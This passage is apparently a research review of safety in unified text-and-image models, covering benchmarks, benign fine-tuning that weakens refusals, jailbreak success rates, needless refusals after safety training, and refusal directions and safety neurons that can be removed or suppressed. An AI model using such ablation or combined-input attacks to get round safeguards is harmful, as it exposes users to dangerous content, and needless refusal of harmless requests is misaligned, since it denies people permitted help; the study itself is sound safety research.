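Peng and colleagues also measured how three of the models begin their answers to 630 harmful text prompts. The first token matters because an autoregressive model conditions the rest of the answer on it. An answer that begins with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that begins with "Step" probably won't.

Let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v as the first token. The researchers calculated its entropy,

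H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

which is close to zero when the model is almost certain how to begin. They also added up the probability of a set of refusal words, R:

refusal mass = Σ p(v) over all v in R

A third measure, the refusal margin, compares refusal words with their competitors. It is positive when the refusal words are ahead.

| Model | Entropy | Refusal mass | Refusal margin | Explicit refusals in full answers |
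|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.942 | +7.5 | 27.3% |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.173 | −6.4 | 30.8% |
| Bagel | 2.880 | 0.00002 | −11.9 | 16.2% |

The most likely first token of a response has an average probability of 97% in Qwen and 29% in Bagel. Peng and colleagues give no formula for the margin, but it may be a difference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If so, Bagel's strongest refusal word was typically about 150,000 times less likely than its main competitor, while Qwen's was about 1,900 times more likely.

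The last two columns are inconsistent. A refusal mass of 0.942 implies that about 94% of Qwen's sampled answers would start with a refusal word, yet the judge found explicit refusals in only 27.3%. Peng and colleagues neither list the refusal words nor explain the gap. The list may include words such as "I", which can begin either a refusal or a harmless reply that redirects the user. Or the judge may have labelled some refusals as merely safe. The comparison with the larger judge can't test this because it combined the "refusal" and "safe" labels. But the original judge matched human annotators on 97.6% of text answers, which makes a large labelling error less likely.

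By contrast, the unified models Bagel and Tar-7B refused more often than their refusal mass implies. Bagel's refusal mass implies about one refusal in 56,000 answers, but the judge counted about 102 in 630. Their refusals must often start with words that are not on the list, or come later in the answer. The experiment therefore shows that both models lost Qwen's usual way of opening a response to a harmful request, but it exaggerates how much caution they lost.

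Peng and colleagues suggest that unified training makes a model's output more varied, so the model is less likely to begin with one of the few openings that safety training taught it. They also noticed that the model Tar sometimes produced image tokens during text-only tasks, so its text and image outputs may interfere with each other. Neither point shows that learning to generate images weakened the model's text safety, since any training that changes how a model starts its answers could have the same effect.

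### Did learning to make images cause the loss?

Peng and colleagues call the effect "unification-induced safety degradation", a term they apply to the whole process of turning a language model into a unified model. That process usually changes the model's architecture, training data, objectives and weights at once. Developers of current open models generally do not repeat the safety training afterwards.

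Ordinary fine-tuning can produce the same kind of loss. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using harmless text. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Qwen3-8B originally complied with 3.1% of harmful requests. After the researchers updated all its weights for 200 steps on general instructions or coding tasks, it complied with between 40.6% and 70.8%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. Compliance rose less when they trained small adapters instead, but it still reached 33.7%.

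The kind of training text mattered more than whether it mentioned anything dangerous. After adapter training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a plan when asked how to rob a bank. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refused. But training on GSM8K weakened refusals in one of Cao and colleagues' other models, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that it caused a substantial loss of safety in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The details of the training therefore matter as well as the data.

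The problem also appears in models that take sound as input, so a model can evidently become less safe without learning to generate images. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless audio raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) from single digits to as much as 87%.

To find out what the fine-tuned models had lost, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier run on a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the separation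 fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

The most likely explanation is that these models still encode whether a request is harmful but no longer use that information to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing, near the model's output. If only this link breaks, safety would be easy to lose but also fairly easy to restore. However, a probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The test was also relatively easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from new sources, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. Uni-SafeBench includes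 no such probe, so it doesn't show whether Bagel still recognises harmful requests as harmful when it answers them.

The other comparisons in Uni-SafeBench do not isolate the effect of image generation either. Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro, which was safe on 63.5% of text requests, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which was safe on 97.8%. But DeepSeek-VL-Chat had safety training, and Janus-Pro started from a base model without it. DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer match because it started from the same base model as Janus-Pro and reads images but does not make them. It was safe on 64.8% of text requests, almost the same as Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro was safe less often on harmful questions about harmless pictures (46.0% against 61.0%), so learning to make images may have reduced safety, though by less than the gap with DeepSeek-VL-Chat suggests. The training of Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Base also differed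 in other ways that could explain this result.

Emu3 responded safely to 17.3% of text requests. Peng and colleagues list its backbone as "Llama-8B" but give no score for a Llama model, so we can't tell whether Emu3 became less safe when it learned to make images. If "Llama-8B" refers only to the network's design, and Emu3's developers trained its weights from scratch, then there was no earlier model whose safety it could have lost.

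Bagel's large drop in text safety is weak evidence about next-token image generation because Bagel is a hybrid. It generates images with a flow-matching head, which *FlexUMM* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reuses. Show-o2 is also a hybrid but kept most of its text safety, while Tar-7B, which has image tokens in its vocabulary, lost more than Show-o2 but less than Bagel. How a model generates images therefore does not predict how much safety it loses. The training recipe may matter more. Show-o2's two-stage training was designed to protect its language ability and may also have preserved some of its text safety.

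A convincing test would compare copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One would learn to read and make images, as Bagel did, and another would train for equally long on text alone, both without safety examples. If the text-only copy also fell to about 51%, image generation would not be needed to explain Bagel's loss. If it stayed near 98%, the cause would lie somewhere in the multimodal training, and a third copy that learned only to read images would help narrow it down.

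Cao and colleagues' experiments are the nearest substitute for the text-only copy. Their fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models complied with 41% to 71% of harmful requests, and Bagel's text answers were unsafe in context 46% of the time. The requests and judges differed, the fine-tuning was short, and Bagel was built on Qwen2.5 rather than Qwen3. Still, text training alone can evidently cause a loss of safety about as large as Bagel's, so there is no good reason yet to attribute Bagel's loss to image generation.

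### Restoring safety and its cost

A unified model can be safe in text if its developers train it to be. Chameleon, which had safety training, responded safely to 99.8% of Uni-SafeBench's text requests, although Peng and colleagues could not test its image generation. It scored only 24.5% on MMBench, a standard test of how well models answer questions about pictures. Needless refusals, weak ability or both could explain the low score, and Uni-SafeBench can't show which because all its requests are harmful.

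Developers can also try to prevent the loss. *RefusalGuard* presents a fine-tuning method designed to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals. On GSM8K, it kept models much safer than standard adapter training did, and their mathematics scores stayed competitive. These models were learning new text tasks. Learning to generate images is a much larger change, so the method might not protect a model as well.

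*Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes safety training for a unified model's image requests. The researchers used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. They first taught Janus-Pro to associate these pictures with a rare expression. Because Janus-Pro can switch between text and image tokens, they could then train it to answer unsafe prompts with the sentence "I cannot generate images of harmful content." But only one of the trained models ever refused when a prompt used the rare expression. The others could still draw the forbidden content from that expression, which their refusal training had not covered.

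*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains that multimodal models typically inherit most of their safety from the language model, because safety examples that combine text and images are harder to collect than text-only ones. It proposes a remedy that strengthens a refusal signal found in text and needs no retraining.

The best figures on the side effects of restoring safety come from models that read images but do not make them. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of safety training on LLaVA-CoT, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They measured how often jailbreaks succeeded and how often the model refused harmless requests that contain something suspicious, such as the instruction "Shoot!!" with a picture of a basketball game.

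| Safety training | Attack success rate | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Self-guided (Yousaf and colleagues) | 1.7% | 55.9% |

VLGuard stopped almost every attack, but the model then also refused 97% of the harmless requests. These requests are deliberately borderline, so the model would refuse a far smaller share of everyday requests. Standard tests of usefulness largely miss these refusals because they contain few borderline requests.

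Yousaf and colleagues trace some of the needless refusals to the source of the training examples. Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align use reasoning written by a stronger model, and the model being trained copies the stronger model's threshold for refusing along with its reasoning. In the self-guided method, LLaVA-CoT writes its own examples. The researchers guide it to reason about the harm in a harmful request and then, in a separate step, to write a safe answer. It answers harmless requests without guidance. This method and Think-in-Safety used the same requests, so the drop in needless refusals from 71.7% with Think-in-Safety to 55.9% with the self-guided method came from changing the answers. The model still refused almost twice as many harmless requests as before any safety training.

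A written warning is an easier fix, but it works less well when the harmful request is in an image. Yousaf and colleagues added an instruction telling LLaVA-CoT that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The attack success rate fell from 55.6% to zero when the request was in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when it was written inside an image.

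## Does a model that refuses in words also refuse in pictures?

Every image token encodes part of a picture, and none expresses a refusal. A model can therefore refuse an image request only by writing text before the image begins, and many systems don't allow this.

Suppose a model can switch freely between text and images. Ignoring any words it writes first, the probability that prompt x leads to picture z has two factors:

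p(z | x) = p(start | x) · p(z | x, start)

Here "start" is the marker that opens an image. The first factor is the chance that the model draws an image, and the second determines what it draws. Text-only refusal training lowers the first factor but doesn't train the second directly. If the software inserts the marker itself, the first factor becomes 1 and the model can no longer refuse.

In Janus-Pro's standard image mode, the software opens the model's reply with the image marker, as *Modal Aphasia* explains, and the model then fills in a fixed number of image tokens (576 in the version that Lee and colleagues tested). The image generator in Harmon, another open model, also always returns an image. Neither can refuse, so the refusal rate must be zero whatever the model learned about harm from text.

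*Modal Aphasia* separates the two factors in an experiment with pictures of feet. The researchers trained models to refuse 110 prompts for such pictures and to answer 110 harmless prompts with a short agreement and the image marker. When the trained models could respond in text or images, they refused 89% of requests that named feet and none of the harmless ones, but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. The models still drew feet when the researchers forced them into image mode. The training had changed which requests led the models to start a picture, but it hadn't removed their ability to draw feet.

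A model also has to predict what a picture will show to refuse in advance, and it may not have access to that knowledge when it generates text. The same researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to reproduce nine film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The pictures failed about 6% of the items on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. In a controlled version, they trained Janus-Pro and Harmon to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models mostly drew the right eyes, hair and accessories, but answered questions about these features little better than chance.

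### Seven tasks, two kinds of output

UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues' benchmark from March 2026, contains 6,802 test cases in seven combinations of input and output. In four, the model produces an image by drawing from text, editing a picture, combining two pictures, or, over four turns of conversation, creating a picture and then editing it three times. In the other three, it writes a reply to a request given as text, shown in an image, or split between the two.

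Each case starts from an "unsafe trigger", the researchers' term for the smallest element that breaks a rule, such as "knife attack" or "phishing email". They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help expand these triggers into 781 harmful target images and 1,226 harmful target texts. They then wrote four cases for each target image and three for each target text, one per task, for a total of 6,802. In the editing and combining tasks, each input looks harmless alone, but the combination is harmful.

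Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each classified every output as harmful or not and rated its risk from 0 to 3, where 0 is a refusal, 1 is harmless and 3 is high risk. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over these three judges. A dash means Lee and colleagues did not test the model on that task.

| Model | Text to image | Editing | Combining | Multi-turn editing | Text to text | Image to text | Image and text to text |
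|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| Bagel | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 22.6 | 36.3 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |

GPT-5's lowest rate on an image task is twice its highest rate on a text task. Gemini and Bagel also each have higher rates on every image task than on any text task, though Bagel's lowest image rate is only half a point above its highest text rate.

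Nexus-GEN is an exception. Its attack success rates for drawing from text and answering in text are almost the same, and its multi-turn rate is less than half of either. Two other open models, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1, also have slightly lower average rates on image tasks than on text tasks. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often resist attacks on complicated image tasks because they don't understand the instructions. This would also explain why attacks that involved combining images succeeded more often on commercial systems (39.2% on average) than on open models (27.6%). But in the other main benchmark of unified models, Peng and colleagues found that harmful image editing was the least safe of seven tasks.

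Show-o's results illustrate how a weak model can look safe. When harmful instructions appeared inside an image, its attack success rate was 0.0% and its average risk rating was 1.00. Frequent refusals would have pulled that average towards zero, so Show-o almost always gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, probably because it couldn't read the instruction.

### Where the refusals came from

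Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a model-level refusal if its first 20 characters contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". On text tasks, Gemini's refusals were mostly system-level, unlike GPT-5's. On image tasks, both products refused only at the system level. The open models showed no sign of working filters.

GPT-5 produced fewer harmful results than Gemini mainly because it refused more often. Its advantage on image tasks therefore seems to come from the checks around the image generator. Similar checks still block much of the unsafe output in newer products. For one version of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI classified 21.9% of test outcomes as unsafe images that it blocked and 1.09% as unsafe images that reached the user.

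But an error message doesn't show what caused it. A filter may have blocked the prompt or the finished picture, or the chat model may have declined to pass the request on. So the lack of written refusals doesn't prove that GPT-5 failed to recognise the harm.

To test recognition more directly, Lee and colleagues asked the models whether their own outputs were unsafe, and compared the answers with the judges' verdicts:

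SAS = (number of outputs on which model and judge agree) / (number of outputs)

Most leading models had a self-awareness score (SAS) of around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest risk but also a low SAS, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off between behaving safely and recognising harm.

The score is hard to interpret because it depends on how often a model's outputs are unsafe. If 60% of them are, a model that calls everything unsafe scores 60% even if it can't tell safe outputs from unsafe ones. GPT-5 would score about 92% on text tasks and 70% on image tasks by calling everything safe. Its low actual score suggests that it often flagged outputs the judges had passed, perhaps because it was reacting to the harmful request rather than to its own harmless reply. It would be more informative to report separately how many unsafe outputs a model catches and how many safe ones it flags by mistake.

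### How much of the gap is about pictures?

UniSAFE's image and text tasks have different targets, so only comparisons within each group are like for like. The image targets fall into seven categories of harm, including breaches of copyright. The text targets fall into nine, including cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm. The standard of harm may differ too. A picture of someone threatening another person with a kitchen knife counts as unsafe, although it could be a still from a crime film, whereas a criminal could use a complete phishing email directly.

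If anything, the text requests should be harder to refuse than the drawing prompts, because many of them appear to have an innocent purpose, such as preparing security training, while the drawing prompts describe the harmful scene. This innocent wording may be why Show-o2 gave harmful answers to 54.1% of UniSAFE's text requests but was unsafe on only about 11% of the text requests in Peng and colleagues' benchmark.

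The choice of judge matters as well. GPT-5's attack success rate on requests split between image and text was 5.1% according to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.5% according to GPT-5 nano. Lee and colleagues also had people rate a sample of outputs, and report a correlation of 0.962 between their ratings and the AI judges'. But a high correlation can hide a consistent difference in level. Averaged over tasks, the risk ratings were:

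| Model | Images, AI judges | Text, AI judges | Images, people | Text, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Qwen | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

People and AI judges gave the pictures similar ratings, but people rated the texts as considerably riskier than the AI judges did. With human ratings, the gap between images and text disappears for Qwen and shrinks from 0.31 to 0.09 for Gemini. It remains large only for GPT-5, where it falls from 0.55 to 0.34. Much of the gap in the AI ratings may therefore exist because the AI judges are too lenient about text.

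The commercial results do not compare two outputs of a single model either. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for Gemini's image tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for its text tasks. The Qwen results also combine two models, Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers accessed GPT-5 through a single interface, but its architecture is not public, and *Modal Aphasia* says it may call a separate model for images. UniSAFE therefore shows how products behave, which is what matters to their users, but not whether a single model refuses in both text and images.

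Bagel and Janus-Pro each use one model to generate both text and images. Their attack success rates were 12 and 14 percentage points higher when generating images from text than when answering in text. But their software doesn't let them refuse in image mode, so we can't tell from the difference whether they would have refused if they could.

Lee and colleagues also argue that more capable models are riskier, based on four models: Show-o, Janus-Pro, Bagel and UniWorld-V1. They report a correlation of 0.53 between GenEval scores and attack success on images, and 0.96 between MMMU scores and attack success on text. Recalculating from their table gives −0.28 and 0.90. The image correlation differs because the table's rates include editing for some models but not others, and counting only text-to-image generation gives 0.53 again. With four data points, two unrelated, normally distributed measures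 have a 1 − |r| chance of showing a correlation at least as strong as r in either direction. That chance is 47% for 0.53 and 10% for 0.90, so neither result is good evidence of a general trend.

### Are unified models riskier than diffusion models?

A model that understands more of what users ask for can also draw more of the harmful things they ask for. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five unified models: Bagel, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U.

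The researchers used 1,184 prompts that might lead to sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political content. Most came from the forum 4chan, the image site Lexica and an existing collection of unsafe prompts called I2P. Another 30 were short templates with an unsafe phrase inserted, and 30 more were longer, more descriptive versions of those templates. With all external filters switched off, each model made ten images per prompt, for a total of 82,880. OpenAI's Moderation API then labelled each image safe or unsafe. In a check on 400 images, it agreed with human annotators 89.2% of the time.

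The diffusion models generally produced the fewest unsafe images. On the longer templates, 28.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% of those from Turbo were unsafe. The unified models ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus-Pro.

This is partly because the diffusion models often failed to produce a usable picture. Leng and colleagues took 50 of the 4chan prompts, which tend to use slang and complicated sentences, and wrote a harmless version of each. They then counted damaged images, which were either meaningless pixels or pictures that only displayed text.

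| Damaged images | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Turbo version | Bagel | Janus | Janus-Pro | TokenFlow | VILA-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80.0% | 66.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts | 75.5% | 66.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |

Harmless prompts failed about as often as unsafe ones, so the diffusion models' failures weren't refusals of unsafe content. But the Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe, which improved these models' scores.

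A fairer comparison would leave out damaged images. The supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* allows a rough estimate for the 4chan prompts, using a second classifier that agreed with people 73.5% of the time. That classifier labelled 7.6% of Turbo's images unsafe. If 66% of Turbo's images were damaged and counted as safe, the unsafe rate among intact images would be 0.076 / 0.34 ≈ 22%, higher than for every unified model except VILA-U. The same calculation gives 6% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, lower than for any unified model. These estimates probably overcorrect, because the researchers chose the 50 prompts partly for their complexity.

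The supplement contains other exceptions to the overall pattern. According to the second classifier, Janus produced a smaller share of unsafe images than either diffusion model on both sets of templates. FLUX.1-schnell, an additional diffusion model, reached 49.0% on the short templates, compared with 39.0% for Janus and 39.7% for TokenFlow. Unified models were riskier on average in these tests, but differences between individual models were often larger than the difference between the two groups.

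The models differed most clearly when Leng and colleagues translated the longer templates into Chinese. Neither diffusion model produced any unsafe images, because their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the prompt, but Janus still produced unsafe images 18.3% of the time.

These results support the idea that better understanding increases the measured risk, but they don't show that next-token generation does. Bagel is classed as a unified model here, but it generates images by flow matching. Qwen-Image, a diffusion model that uses a language model to process its prompts, had the highest attack success rate for text-to-image generation in UniSAFE, at 73.1%. A diffusion model can evidently be just as risky when it understands the request. Poor understanding is also a bad safeguard because it spoils harmless requests just as often.

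### Telling their pictures from photographs

Better understanding may also make fake images harder to detect. Leng and colleagues generated 14,000 images from ordinary captions and tested two commercial detectors and two from researchers on them. The detectors generally missed more images from the unified models than from the diffusion models. In one set, the detector AIorNot-SigLIP2 recognised 47.8% of Janus's images and 60.0% of VILA-U's as fake, but more than 81% of those from each diffusion model.

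Most of this gap seems to come from the detectors' training data. When the researchers retrained the DE-FAKE detector from scratch on 21,000 real images and 21,000 fakes from all seven models, it recognised more than 90% of each model's images. When all the training fakes came from Janus, it became nearly perfect on Janus but did poorly on the other models. A detector therefore needs examples from many generators, and new generators keep appearing.

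Even the detector trained on all seven models was less accurate when the prompts were more detailed. Its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% on TokenFlow's images and from 98.2% to 87.7% on VILA-U's, but stayed near 99.7% on Turbo's. Leng and colleagues conclude that unified models turn the extra detail into more realistic pictures. But the detector was trained on images made from short captions, so unfamiliar content may have contributed to the drop.

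### Can a model check its own pictures?

A model that understands pictures could also check the pictures it generates and catch harmful ones. This has an advantage over refusing in advance, because the model can examine the finished picture instead of predicting what it will show.

Some evidence suggests that unified models are more cautious when they write than when they draw. Leng and colleagues suspected that these models make harmful prompts worse by adding detail, so they had three of them rephrase the longer templates. The average toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, instead fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for Bagel, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro toned the prompts down the most, yet it produced the highest share of unsafe images when given the original prompts. This is better evidence of a difference between writing and drawing than UniSAFE's product results, because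 the same model did both, although toning down a request is a different task from refusing it.

A developer can use this caution by making the model write before it draws. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) reports that a written planning step consistently lowered the attack success rate, partly because the plans described the scene in more neutral terms. The user then gets a milder picture rather than a refusal. But the protection is limited, as several attack papers have shown that users can still get harmful pictures out of unified models.

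Self-checking can also guide training. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes a method in which a unified model identifies its own unsafe images without human labels, and developers use its judgments to correct its codebook. The paper reports safer images from five unified models, including versions of Janus and VILA-U, so the models' judgments must contain useful information. But the method averages over many pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so it can tolerate individual mistakes. A model that had to approve every picture before the user saw it would need to be more reliable, and the self-awareness scores in UniSAFE give little reason to expect such reliability.

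A separate checker can also fail. When Leng and colleagues added an image filter to Bagel, the share of unsafe pictures on the short templates fell from 47.3% to 26.7%, so the filter caught fewer than half of them. Self-checking would have to do better than this to be worth relying on, and nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same pictures.

### Video

The evidence is most limited for video. The January 2026 survey *Robotic Video World Models* describes safeguards for video models as far less developed than those for language models, and existing safety benchmarks as too narrow.

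*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five video generators, none of them a unified model. Each of the 392 cases combines a starting image with a written instruction. The two are often harmless separately but can together lead to a harmful video, such as one showing two political rivals in an embrace that never happened. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was, based on frames from it. The average scores ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for CogVideoX, an open diffusion model. Filters that examined only the text or only the image failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories of harm.

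Ability and safety are as hard to separate in video models as in still-image models. CogVideoX scored highest for both video quality and unsafe content, and Gen-3 Turbo scored lowest for both. The two commercial systems, Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, also had filters that rejected some requests. The tested versions, such as Kling 1.0, were already old when the benchmark appeared in June 2026.

Commercial video products rely at least partly on system-level checks. For Sora 2, OpenAI describes automated detection systems that scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

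Some products already generate both text and video. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), Gemini Omni Flash combines Gemini's intelligence with the company's generative media models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* describes it as a single model that produces video alongside text. Google DeepMind says it used safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) to improve the model. But no public benchmark appears to cover video generation by unified models. UniSAFE and Peng and colleagues' benchmark test still images but not video, so there is no independent measure of how often such a model refuses to make a video of something it would refuse to write about.

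## Do text and images share the internal signals behind refusal?

Text and images share these signals to some extent, at least in models that read images. Researchers can find a refusal signal using text alone and then use it to make such a model refuse harmful images and videos. They can also move a safety signal from a language model into a separate image generator. But no published study appears to have tested whether a refusal signal found in text affects the image tokens that a fully autoregressive model generates.

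### What a refusal direction is

Each layer of a transformer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. To find a refusal direction, researchers run two sets of prompts through a model, harmful ones that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers. They average the activations of each set at one layer, usually at the last token before the answer, and subtract:

d = μ_refused − μ_answered

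Dividing d by its length gives a direction d̂ of length 1. As *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) explains, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to an activation h:

h′ = h + α · d̂

A positive α pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative α pushes it towards complying. Researchers can also remove the direction altogether:

h′ = h − (h · d̂) · d̂

Here h · d̂ is the activation's score along the direction. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that reliably controls refusal should cause or strengthen refusals when added and suppress them when removed.

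This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose the answered prompts average (1, 2) and the refused prompts average (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The answered prompts have an average score of 2.2, and the refused prompts 7.2. A new request with the activation (2, 1) scores 2.0, so it looks like a request the model would answer. Adding 3 · d̂ moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5.0, closer to the refused prompts' average score. Removing the direction from the original activation instead gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero.

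### Using a text direction on images and video

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* extracts refusal directions from text prompts and applies them to five models that accept images as input. Its method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), needs no unsafe images.

The researchers began with a simpler version, which pushes higher-scoring activations further towards refusal. At most layers, this made three models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But it also caused needless refusals. When steered at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe images.

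This happens because any image, whatever it shows, shifts the activation partly along the refusal direction. To continue the example, suppose a harmless photograph produces the activation (7, 5) and a harmful one (10, 9). They score 8.2 and 13.2, so even the harmless photograph scores higher than the average refused text prompt. Steering then pushes both further towards refusal.

MARS corrects for this with randomly coloured images, which have no meaning but cause much the same shift. It subtracts their average activation from each new input's activation. If this average is (8, 7), the harmless photograph becomes (−1, −2) and scores −2.2, while the harmful one becomes (2, 2) and scores 2.8. MARS steers only inputs with positive scores. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without the correction and 7.3% with it.

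MARS moves an activation by the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of the two text averages, which is meant to keep the result within the range that the text data covers. The score therefore determines whether MARS steers an input, but not how far. MARS acts at one layer, which the researchers choose using text and the coloured images. While the model writes its answer, MARS steers only the first token, because the later tokens depend on it.

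The table shows refusal rates in percent. A dash means that the researchers give no video result.

| Model | Safe images, before | Safe images, with MARS | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, with MARS | Unsafe videos, before | Unsafe videos, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | – | – |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 28.8 | 69.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
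| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 78.5 | 28.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 26.2 | 78.2 |

Qwen3-VL gained 59.4 percentage points on video, even though the researchers used no videos to find or correct the direction. InternVL3.5 gained only 7.2 points. These results cover only unsafe videos, so they don't show how often the steered models would refuse harmless ones.

The study used four benchmarks for safety and two for general ability. General ability barely changed in four of the models, but Qwen3.5's score on MMMU, a university-level test, fell from 50.8 to 38.2. Refusal rates can overstate safety, because the researchers counted any answer containing a standard refusal phrase as a refusal. On a set of jailbreak images, the steered InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of requests, but a safety classifier rated only 79.8% of its answers as safe, so at least 8% of the answers contained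 a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe.

All five models take in images, and most were tested on video too, but they answer only in text. MARS changes whether they write a refusal after seeing something harmful. It doesn't show whether the same direction would affect images that a model generates.

### Do the same neurons carry safety?

A direction combines many numbers in an activation, so two kinds of input could share a direction without relying on the same neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for shared neurons in ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced a neuron's value with its average on safe requests and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of starting its reply with refusal words. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron only if its effect was clearly larger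 than that of a random sample of other neurons. They then silenced these neurons and searched twice more, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

They found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model for harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total, and between zero and nine for harmful images. To separate the effect of the image from that of the words, they paired every image with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps in the activity shown. Silencing the few visual neurons reduced refusals on images similar to those used in the search, but had little consistent effect on new ones.

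Harmful images seem to trigger part of the same refusal mechanism as harmful text. Silencing the text neurons reduced refusals by an average of 20 percentage points when the question was neutral and only the image was harmful, compared with 43 points for direct harmful requests in text. The search did not find a small, separate group of neurons for images.

Li and colleagues also conclude that about five directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-VL only weakly support this. Removing five text directions reduced refusals by only 5 points, and removing 100 reduced them by 7, so these directions had little control over refusal. Removing one visual direction reduced refusals by 30 points, and removing 50 reduced them by 53, but removing the same numbers of random directions reduced them by 5 and 25. Subtracting the effect of random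 removal leaves 25 points for one visual direction and 28 points for 50 directions, so almost all of the measured effect comes from a single direction.

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion about whether text and images share these signals. They listed the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on harmful inputs, then discarded those that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless inputs. They did this separately for text, images and audio, and kept the neurons that appeared on all three lists.

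Suppressing these shared neurons raised the average attack success rate from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA-1.5. Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed the rate by about one percentage point, and general ability barely changed in either case. The researchers then fine-tuned only the shared neurons, using text, images and audio. On a video safety benchmark, this lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate from 30.6% to 16.6%, even though the training included no videos.

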